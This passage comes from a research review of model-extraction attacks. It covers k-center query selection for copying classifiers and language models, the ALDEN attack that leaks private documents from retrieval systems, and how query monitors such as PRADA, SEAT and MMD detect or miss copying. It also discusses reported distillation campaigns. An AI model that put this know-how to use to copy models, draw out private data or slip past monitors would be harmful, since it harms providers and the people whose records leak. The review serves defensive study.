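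The covering guarantee no longer applies either, because a half-trained substitute may give a cat and a dog the same probabilities when the original labels them differently.

The table shows agreement in percent, with random selection first and k-center second.

| Task | 10,000 queries | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.6 / 95.8 | 95.2 / 95.7 | 95.9 / 96.5 | 97.5 / 97.8 | 97.4 / 98.0 |
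| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 63.8 / 64.2 | 68.9 / 71.0 | 71.4 / 73.0 | 75.3 / 74.7 | 76.8 / 78.3 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 67.7 / 70.9 | 77.7 / 81.0 | 79.5 / 83.6 | 82.1 / 85.8 | 83.8 / 85.9 |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 76.5 / 77.1 | 78.2 / 81.2 | 79.5 / 82.0 | 81.3 / 84.0 | 82.4 / 84.0 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 71.7 / 77.7 | 78.8 / 79.0 | 74.7 / 80.2 | 80.7 / 81.6 | 79.2 / 82.9 |
| AG News (news by topic) | 74.5 / 75.9 | 80.4 / 79.6 | 82.8 / 84.2 | 84.0 / 85.0 | 84.2 / 86.0 |

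K-center had the higher agreement in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and its average lead was 2.0 points. Its agreement was lower on CIFAR-10 with 25,000 queries (74.71% against 75.33%) and on AG News with 15,000 (79.63% against 80.39%). The largest gain was on IMDB with 10,000 queries, where agreement rose from 71.67% to 77.67%.

Some of the large gains may be luck. On IMDB, agreement under random selection fell by four points when the budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries, which more data should not cause. The table gives one figure for each setting and no measure of how much it would vary between runs. K-center still led in 28 of 30 comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance, so it probably did help, but the size of the gain on any one task is uncertain.

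The gain was much larger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Pal, Gupta and colleagues copied a classifier for it in an earlier version of the study, *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), but left the experiment out of the 2020 paper. K-center raised agreement over random selection from 62.36% to 71.37% with 10,000 queries and from 71.57% to 82.90% with 30,000, so it did about as well with 10,000 queries as random selection with 30,000. Including this task raises k-center's average lead from 2.0 to 3.1 points.

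Nobody has established why Fashion-MNIST was so different. One possibility is that the original classifier gives most ImageNet photographs the same few labels because they have little in common with greyscale pictures of clothes. K-center would then help by selecting photographs that the substitute assigns to the rarer labels. The small gain on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation, since its photographs show animals and vehicles that also appear in ImageNet.

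### How much the gain is worth

On CIFAR-10, raising the number of randomly selected queries from 10,000 to 30,000 increased agreement by 13 points, while using k-center selection at the larger budget added 1.4 points. On GTSRB, the same increase in queries added 16 points, and k-center added two to four.

The number of queries saved is a fairer measure of k-center's value. With 15,000 queries on GTSRB, k-center reached 81.0% agreement. Random selection would need about 22,900 queries to match that, based on linear interpolation between its neighbouring results. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 19,100 queries. K-center therefore saved about 7,900 queries on GTSRB and 4,100 on CIFAR-10.

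Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, put the 2023 price of a query to a commercial image service at about a tenth of a cent. At that price, k-center saved the attacker four to eight dollars. The saving matters more where a service limits the number of queries or charges much more for each one.

The form of the answers mattered more than the selection rule. When the original classifier returned a probability for every label instead of the label alone, agreement after 10,000 queries rose from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on GTSRB. A company that stops returning probabilities can therefore lower agreement by several times the amount k-center raises it, but customers who rely on the probabilities lose them too.

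### Whether the copy helps with further attacks

Some attackers want a copy so that they can prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give the wrong label. They develop the changes on the copy and hope that the original makes the same errors. K-center gave no consistent advantage here:

| Task | Random | K-center | Closeness to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
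| MNIST | 49.8% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.3% | 84.3% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.5% | 93.8% |

The figures show how often the original classifier mislabelled the altered inputs. The last column gives results for a rule that selects items close to the substitute's decision boundary, where a slight change would alter an item's label. This rule helped on MNIST but made little difference elsewhere.

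A copy can also agree closely with the original and still be a poor guide to its mistakes. In one of Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had 45,000 of the original's training images and used the same network design. The substitute agreed with the original on 93.5% of test images. It gave the same label on 98% of the images the original classified correctly, but on only 21% of those the original got wrong. With two other originals, substitutes reproduced 44% and 51% of the mistakes. A good classifier makes few mistakes, so a copy can miss most of them and still agree with it closely. A two-point gain in agreement from k-center is therefore a poor measure of how many more failures the copy will reveal.

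### Combining k-center with closeness to the boundary

K-center can spend queries on items that are unusual but easy, while a rule based on the boundary can choose many near-copies of one difficult item. Pal and colleagues combined the two by making a shortlist of items near the boundary and applying k-center to it. The combination had the highest agreement in 8 of the 15 image comparisons. K-center alone won five and the boundary rule alone won two. (The researchers did not use the boundary rule on text, because the method for finding small changes works on images.)

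The count of wins overstates how well the combination did. Averaged over the 15 comparisons, its agreement differed from that of k-center alone by less than 0.01 points. Most of its wins were by small margins, and it lost by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries. With so few queries, the substitute's boundary may have been a poor approximation of the original's.

A query-monitoring defence of the time also failed to flag the attack.

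### Later comparisons of selection rules

K-center lost its advantage in a later comparison, *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). The attacker had 30,000 queries and a pool of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The original classifiers were larger than those in *ActiveThief* and again returned only labels. *Army of Thieves* also proposed an attack that trains five different networks and queries the images on which their combined prediction is least certain. The table shows agreement in percent.

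| Selection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.9 | 42.8 | 61.2 | 36.9 |
| K-center | 75.7 | 42.8 | 61.2 | 37.7 |
| Five networks | 83.0 | 49.9 | 64.9 | 41.7 |
| Five networks and k-center | 82.6 | 50.4 | 69.7 | 50.2 |

K-center alone matched random selection on two datasets, did slightly better on one and slightly worse on another. Adding it to the five-network attack made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but added 4.7 points on Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) and 8.5 on CUBS-200 (200 species of bird). K-center also improved another attack, Black-Box Dissector, on Caltech-256 and CUBS-200, but made it worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

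Jindal and colleagues think k-center helped with the birds because the species differ only subtly. That cannot be the whole explanation, since k-center alone gained less than a point on the same birds. It seems to have needed another method to find useful images first, so that it could then remove the repetition among them.

The choice of network made a bigger difference than k-center did on CIFAR-10. Of the five networks tested, the best agreed with the original classifier 87.1% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the network that shared the original's design. But altered images prepared on the network with the highest agreement fooled the original only 55% of the time, compared with 98% for images prepared on the network with the same design. An attacker who chose between these two copies by agreement alone would pick the worse one for preparing further attacks.

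*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) also selects for variety as one of several steps. The attack shortlists the public items about which the substitute is most uncertain, keeps a varied subset, and then narrows this to the items on which the substitute and the original differ most. With about 1,000 to 8,500 queries, it produced copies with roughly 60% to 95% of the original's accuracy. The distribution of the copies' predictions was two to four times closer to the original's than with existing attacks based on active learning. K-center was among the rules they compared it with. The results support combining the three steps but don't show how much selecting for variety contributed.

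Differences in set-up make these results hard to compare. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks were comparable. Most of the papers did not state what they assumed the attacker knew.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues retested a version of the combined rule from *ActiveThief* on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The pool held 45,000 images made by an image generator. With 10,000 or 20,000 queries, the rule raised agreement by 1.2 to 5.2 points over random selection. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, the results ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 3.1. The researchers suggest that the early substitutes had been trained on too few answers to identify useful images.

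Two of the largest gains are also partly due to a weak baseline. For one of the three originals, the copy's agreement with the original under random selection fell from 72.1% at 5,000 queries to 69.2% at 20,000, where the rule's lead was 4.5 points. The experiment did not test k-center or the boundary rule alone, so it cannot separate their contributions. K-center also had less influence than in the original version, because it only halved each shortlist.

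### The data an attacker already holds

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that extraction attacks in research succeed mainly because of the attacker's data, and much less because of the choice of queries. If an attacker already has data like the original model's training data, they say, the original does little more than label it, and another source of labels could do the same.

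They use a simple example to explain why queries unlike the training data sometimes work. If the boundary between two classes is a single straight line, an attacker can learn its slope from inputs anywhere along it, including inputs unrelated to the task. If the boundary bends in regions irrelevant to the task, queries there reveal nothing about the part that matters. An attacker who can't tell which inputs are relevant will waste queries on the rest.

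The first experiments assumed an attacker who had only a random share of the original classifier's training data. On CIFAR-10, the original was 95.5% accurate, and copies trained on 10% and 50% of the data were 79.2% and 92.1% accurate. On MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original was 83.6% accurate, and copies trained on the same shares were 77.9% and 81.9% accurate.

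Shafran and colleagues then let the attacker add queries from other sources, up to the size of the original training set. The extra queries improved the copy by up to 50% when the attacker started with only 1% of the CIFAR-10 data, but by at most 1.4% when it started with half.

To find out what the original's answers contributed, the researchers trained copies on the same data using the original's probabilities, the original's labels alone, or the true labels. The copies were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. The original's probabilities helped noticeably only when the attacker had very little relevant data. This fits the large benefit from probabilities in *ActiveThief*, where the attacker had none of the original's training data.

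In another experiment, the original classifier gave consistent but false answers to inputs it classified with low confidence. On CIFAR-10, attackers who relied on other images lost much of their advantage, and some did worse than they would have with only the relevant data they already had. The effect was weaker for text, because ordinary sentences share many words with the original classifier's training data and it classified them with high confidence.

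The researchers used the false answers to test their argument and did not propose them as a defence. Such a defence would also give ordinary users less accurate answers. With the adjustment used in the experiment, the original's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4% at a confidence threshold of 75% and to 84.1% at 90%. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two gentler defences that changed only about 1% of the original's labels, and in most cases these reduced the copy's performance by no more than one point.

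Shafran and colleagues also question whether copying saves money. They estimate that human labels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that sends 20 million artificial queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than about a hundredth of a cent. An attacker with 3,000 relevant images could pay up to 80 cents per query and still break even. But this comparison assumes the copy is as good as the original, and even with 10% of the training data, their copy was 16 points less accurate.

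For attacks of the size in *ActiveThief*, querying the target model costs less than human labelling. Labelling 30,000 images would cost $1,200 at four cents per human label, one of the rates behind the estimate, but $30 at a tenth of a cent per query. The critique is therefore stronger on how much the choice of queries matters than on whether querying saves money. Shafran and colleagues accept that a model may be the cheapest source of labels in fields such as medicine, where experts are expensive.

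*ActiveThief* gives the critique mixed support. An attacker who queried the CIFAR-10 classifier with 100,000 images of random noise got 10.6% agreement, about the same as guessing among ten labels. With 10,000 random ImageNet photographs, agreement was 63.8%. No selection rule made that much difference. But 10,000 random photographs also gave 91.6% agreement on handwritten digits, which look nothing like ImageNet, so the attacker's data need not resemble the original classifier's training data, at least for easy tasks.

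The experiments by Shafran and colleagues do not include k-center, so they cannot show how much it adds with each kind of data. The closest test is in *Attackers Can Do Better*, which varied both the pool and the selection rule for the same original. These are its agreement figures in percent for one CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Pool and selection | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Original's training images, random | 82.5 | 91.0 |
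| Other photographs of the same ten classes, random | 71.5 | 84.7 |
| Artificial images, random | 66.3 | 73.4 |
| Artificial images, combined rule | 68.2 | 78.6 |

With 10,000 queries, the combined rule raised agreement by 5.2 points on the artificial pool. Replacing that pool with other photographs of the same classes raised it by 11.3 points, and replacing it with the original classifier's training images raised it by 17.6. A thousand random training images gave higher agreement than 10,000 carefully chosen artificial ones.

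These figures support the critique's main claim, but other results from the same study count against part of it. Shafran and colleagues concluded that an attacker without relevant data needs an enormous number of queries, and their example used 20 million. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 78.6% agreement with 10,000 queries and no real photographs. They did not present this as a reply, and their attacker had some prior knowledge, since it knew the names of the ten classes and used them to request pictures from a generator that had already learned to depict birds, ships and trucks.

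## Evidence from language models and deployed services

In *ActiveThief*, k-center selection raised the agreement between small classifiers and their copies by about two points, but it gave no consistent gain in later tests. These results may not carry over to language models. A language model can return a thousand words instead of a single label, so each query gives the copier far more to train on. Two language models also rarely write identical answers, so researchers compare a copy with the original by its accuracy on test questions or the similarity of its wording. The copier usually starts from a capable open model rather than an untrained network.

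Language models also perform a wider range of tasks. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes copying a model's general abilities, which takes a broad and varied set of prompts, from copying one narrow ability. K-center selection from a general pool could help with copying general abilities, but most of the prompts it picks would be irrelevant to copying a narrow one.

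No one seems to have published a comparison of k-center and random selection for copying a large language model. The closest evidence comes from a benchmark of extraction methods and from an attack on the private documents that some language models look up.

### More queries without a better copy

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests six ways of copying a language model and ten defences. In the attack tests, the original was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and every copy started as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers built a pool of 100,000 prompts, of which 80% were real requests from chatbot users and the rest came from eleven public sets of questions. They put the pool in one fixed order and took the first 100, 1,000 or 10,000 prompts.

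They tested four of the methods at all three budgets. The table gives each copy's average accuracy (in percent) on six tests, then the similarity of its answers to the original's on 3,000 other prompts. A similarity of 1 means the answers are identical, and 0 means they are about as similar as unrelated texts.

| Method | Source of queries | 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | shared pool | 60.7 / 0.34 | 61.1 / 0.34 | 60.5 / 0.14 |
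| SODA | shared pool | 60.9 / 0.34 | 61.1 / 0.34 | 61.4 / 0.16 |
| Model Leeching | shared pool, put into templates | 61.7 / 0.34 | 61.1 / 0.07 | 56.3 / −0.01 |
| QEDKS | generated during the attack | 59.9 / 0.35 | 59.1 / 0.35 | 57.7 / 0.35 |

Using a hundred times as many queries raised SODA's accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered the accuracy of the other three. In *ActiveThief*, by contrast, extra queries clearly improved most copies. A better selection rule can save queries only if extra queries improve the copy.

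The results may be flat mainly because of what the copies could already do before training. With 100 answers, SeqKD, which trains the copy on the original's answers, updates the copy at most four times. Its 60.7% must therefore be close to what Llama 3.1 could already do, though the results tables give no score for the untrained copy. Extra queries might help more on tests that the copy could not already pass.

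Training the SeqKD copy also went wrong at the largest budget. The share of repeated four-word sequences in its answers rose from 12% to 46%, which probably explains much of the fall in similarity. The number of queries alone cannot explain the fall, because the QEDKS copy's answers stayed as similar to the original's as before.

The benchmark does not isolate the effect of spread-out selection. Four of the six methods used the same 1,000 prompts from the pool, and their copies' accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 61.1% because of differences in training. QEDKS used different prompts, but its training settings also differed from SeqKD's. Its copy was two points less accurate than SeqKD's in the Llama tests and almost six points more accurate in the defence tests. In the defence tests, the original was Qwen2.5 72B and the copies started from Qwen2.5 7B.

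A direct test would need only small changes. Researchers could choose 1,000 prompts from the same pool with k-center and 1,000 at random, train a copy on each set with SeqKD, and repeat this several times to measure the variation. Choosing the prompts would take about 100 million distance calculations, which is little computation compared with running a 70-billion-parameter model.

Researchers doing ordinary fine-tuning also have to choose which prompts to have answered. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) uses k-center, facility location and determinantal point processes as baselines. All three look for variety among prompt embeddings, while the paper's own method looks for variety among tasks. The distinction matters to people copying a model as well as to those testing one, because differently worded prompts can call for the same skill.

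### Drawing private documents out of retrieval systems

K-center made a much bigger difference in an attack with a different goal, extracting passages from a private document collection. Many companies connect a language model to such a collection. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) tested how many of those passages an outsider could get the model to reveal with 250 queries. They built their own test systems from public or artificial data, including medical conversations and emails from the former energy company Enron.

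ALDEN uses k-center to select topic keywords, which guide the wording of new queries. The researchers compared five selection rules on a system running Llama 2 7B, now an old model. The table shows how many different passages leaked.

| Rule for selecting keywords | Medical conversations | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 392 | 404 |
| Most uncertain | 522 | 500 |
| Closest to a decision boundary | 518 | 507 |
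| K-center | 590 | 595 |
| K-center and closeness to a boundary | 513 | 478 |

K-center selection leaked 51% more passages from the medical collection than random selection did, and 47% more from the emails. The table gives one figure for each setting and no measure of variation, but the gap is large and similar in both collections.

Coverage could matter so much more here than in copying classifiers because each passage counts only once, so an attacker gains nothing by returning to a topic whose passages have already leaked. ALDEN also has only 250 queries and a broad goal, which are two of the conditions under which k-center should, in theory, help most.

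K-center selection seems to have increased leakage by drawing more text per query, though the reason is unclear. Less repetition does not explain the gain, because randomly selected queries leaked 414 medical passages including repeats, of which 95% were distinct, while K-center queries leaked 964, of which 61% were distinct. The total of 964 is also puzzling, because the standard set-up retrieved three passages per query, or at most 750 over 250 queries. Lyu and colleagues may have counted fragments of passages separately.

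ALDEN also estimates which topics are common in the collection. In a separate test on medical conversations, in which the attacker knew the field and wanted personal details, Lyu and colleagues tried the two parts separately:

| Parts used | Different passages | Personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning only | 450 | 131 |
| Topic estimate only | 461 | 251 |
| Both | 574 | 349 |

The two parts did about equally well at finding different passages, but the topic estimate found nearly twice as many personal details. Knowing where the valuable material is can help an attacker more than spreading queries widely.

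*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found an advantage in learning from the answers, in this case when extracting the data used to fine-tune a model. It compared spreading queries evenly over topics with changing the spread as answers came in. With the same total budget, the adaptive version did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, although the gains were generally modest.

Lyu and colleagues tested four defences against ALDEN. Rewording each query before retrieval, reordering the retrieved passages and summarizing them all left the number of leaked passages high. Adding random noise to the document embeddings reduced the leaks, especially of personal details, but heavy noise makes the system worse at finding what ordinary users need. Retrieving only passages that match the query more closely also reduced leaks.

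The test systems had no built-in content filters, so the counts may overstate what would leak from a well-protected service. None of the four defences restricted which documents a user could reach. If a system retrieves only documents the user has permission to read, no selection of queries can make it retrieve others.

### How query monitoring works

A company that offers a model can also look for copying in the queries it receives. It usually can't tell from a single query, because copiers ask for summaries, code and explanations just as other customers do. The company therefore examines many queries together and compares them with ordinary traffic.

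Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compared several methods, including two designed for image classifiers. PRADA measures the distance from each query to its nearest neighbour among the earlier ones and checks whether these distances follow a bell curve. SEAT looks for an unusual number of very similar pairs. The researchers' own detector uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a batch of queries X with a batch of ordinary queries Y:

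$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{s}(X,X) + \bar{s}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{s}(X,Y).$$

Here s̄ is the average similarity between two different queries, one from each of the batches named. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the statistic is near zero. The statistic grows when queries resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch. The company calculates it for many pairs of ordinary batches and sets the alarm threshold near the top of the range of results.

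Spread-out queries can look unusual or ordinary, depending on where they come from. Suppose ordinary traffic consists of the eight prompts on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 20, and a monitor measures the average distance between the prompts in a batch:

| Batch | Average distance between prompts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic (all eight prompts) | 7.7 |
| Near-copies: 0, 1 and 2 | 1.3 |
| K-center picks from all eight: 0, 10 and 20 | 13.3 |
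| K-center picks from 0 to 4 only: 0, 2 and 4 | 2.7 |

The near-copies are unusually close together, and the k-center picks from the full pool are unusually far apart. But k-center picks from a narrow pool look almost as close together as the near-copies. A monitor that checks only whether prompts are too similar would miss the third batch.

Liu, Guo and Dong found deviations in both directions in real text. When they set SEAT to raise an alarm for unusually high and unusually low values, instead of only one of the two, its average detection rate rose from 34% to 78%. False alarms also rose, from 7% to 13% of ordinary batches.

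The main comparison covered 14 pairings of attack and ordinary traffic, using batches of 1,500 queries. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm.

| Method | Ordinary traffic | 10% attack queries | All attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 93.7% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted to text | 13.6% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted to text | 7.3% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The older methods worked badly on text without adaptation. The original version of PRADA flagged 52% of ordinary users and 49% of attackers, so the company could not use its alarms to tell the two groups apart.

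MMD's excellent results depend on the attack queries coming from a different source than the ordinary ones. In these experiments they were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts or text based on Wikipedia. In the later benchmark, the three methods examined batches of 50 queries, and the shared pool consisted mostly of real chatbot requests:

| Traffic | MMD | SEAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
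| SeqKD, from the shared pool | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| QEDKS, generated during the attack | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 25% |

MMD flagged every QEDKS batch but missed every SeqKD batch, so small batch size alone does not explain the misses. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method obtains its queries, since QEDKS uses templates and follow-up questions. Nobody has tested k-center picks from the shared pool. They would over-represent isolated requests, so they should be easier to detect than SeqKD's picks, though how much easier is unknown.

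The benchmark's false-alarm figures are very uncertain because the researchers set aside only four ordinary batches. PRADA's 25% rate comes from a false alarm on one batch. Even a detector that raised no alarms on any of the four could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence.

The benchmark's other seven defences do not examine queries. Three alter the answers to make them less useful for training, and their results depended on the attack. ADS, for example, lowered the accuracy of the QEDKS copy by 3.5 points but raised that of the SODA copy by 0.6. Three hide a signal in the answers that is meant to appear in any model trained on them, but the signal often did not appear. The last, DuFFin, is meant to identify a copy from its answers to test questions, but on average it rated unrelated models as more likely to be copies than the actual copies.

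### What companies report about large-scale copying

Developers call this kind of copying distillation, a term that also covers the legitimate practice of training a small model on a larger one's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The volumes are far beyond those in the experiments:

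| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive requests |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |

Later reports describe even larger campaigns. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news summary, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba. In September, three US agencies warned about the practice in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies and said these had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

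Other developers have disclosed less about scale. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to obtain its models' protected reasoning, which the models produce before their final answer and OpenAI withholds from users.

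These reports contain more information about targets than about the variety of queries. Anthropic describes "massive volume concentrated in a few areas" and highly repetitive structures, including variations of one prompt that arrived tens of thousands of times. K-center would usually discard such near-copies, but the repetition does not rule out its use. Anthropic's example prompt is a general instruction to act as a data analyst, which a copier could put in front of thousands of different tasks selected in any way, including by K-center. Varied picks from a narrow pool would also still look narrow compared with a service's whole traffic, as in the example with prompts from 0 to 4.

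Some of the queries came from real users. ClawBeat mentions copiers who gave Claude conversations that users had with the copiers' own models, and others who bought transcripts. These queries reflect those users' interests unless the copier selected among them, and no report says whether any copier did. A company sees only the queries that reach it, not any that the copier rejected.

The reported campaigns may not be typical. Anthropic uses repetition and coordination, among other signs, to find copying, so the cases it detects will tend to be repetitive and coordinated. A smaller campaign with carefully chosen queries would be less likely to appear in a report.

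Given the query volumes, careful selection does not seem to have been essential. A copier who can send 13 million queries has much less reason to choose them carefully than one limited to 10,000. Greedy k-center would also be slow at that scale, since choosing 13 million prompts from a pool of 20 million takes about 260 trillion distance calculations. Copiers could still remove near-duplicates with a faster method, or use k-center on small batches.

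The volumes also don't show how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the size of the performance benefit the core question raised by Anthropic's February disclosure. To measure it, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, and the companies involved have little reason to publish such a test.

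Restricting what a model reveals appears to have a larger effect than any known gain from selection. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data taken by copiers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the reduction was in the amount of Claude's reasoning extracted. In the *ActiveThief* experiments, withholding a classifier's probabilities similarly hurt copiers more than k-center helped them. However, Anthropic measured the amount of data taken, and the quality of the resulting copies may have fallen by much less.

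### What false alarms cost honest testers

A monitor that detects unusual traffic could flag a red-team suite, which is unusual by design. The suite contains harmful requests, often written by a model or from templates, and k-center selection makes it more unusual by favouring isolated prompts. A tester who repeats each prompt to get a reliable score also sends many identical queries. Liu, Guo and Dong measured their 0.3% false-alarm rate on ordinary queries, so the rate for testers could be far higher.

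Even a false-positive rate of 0.3% can mean that most alarms are false. If a service checks 10,000 batches and ten come from copiers, a detector that catches all ten would also flag about 30 honest batches at that rate. At the adapted SEAT's rate of 13.6%, it would flag about 1,360 honest batches.

Monitoring also gets worse if the records of ordinary traffic contain undetected copying. In a test by Liu, Guo and Dong, MMD's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 63% when attack queries made up 5% of those records. A company can reduce this risk by building its records from customers it has reason to trust.

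A tester whose prompts are blocked may lose a fee or get a misleading result. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's new classifiers, but adds that the company may block a legitimate request and still charge for it. If a model would fail on 60 of 300 prompts and the monitor blocks 30 of those 60, a tester who counts the blocked prompts as safe will report a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. The lower figure would be wrong even for the whole service, including the monitor, because the monitor reacted to the pattern of queries, and a user who sent one of the blocked prompts on its own might get the harmful answer.

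Testers can exclude blocked prompts from the count if they know which prompts were blocked. In a June announcement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic said that users can see its interventions against distillation. It also announced other safeguards that users cannot see, which make the model less effective without switching to a different one. Anthropic expected these to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester whose prompts triggered them would unknowingly be measuring an altered model.

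A tester can ask the developer for approved access before starting. But Anthropic lists security research programmes among the routes that copiers exploit most often, and has tightened its checks on applicants. Approved access also lets the developer identify which queries belong to a test. A tester worried about special treatment may therefore want to send a small random sample of ordinary prompts through a normal account too, if the service's terms allow it.
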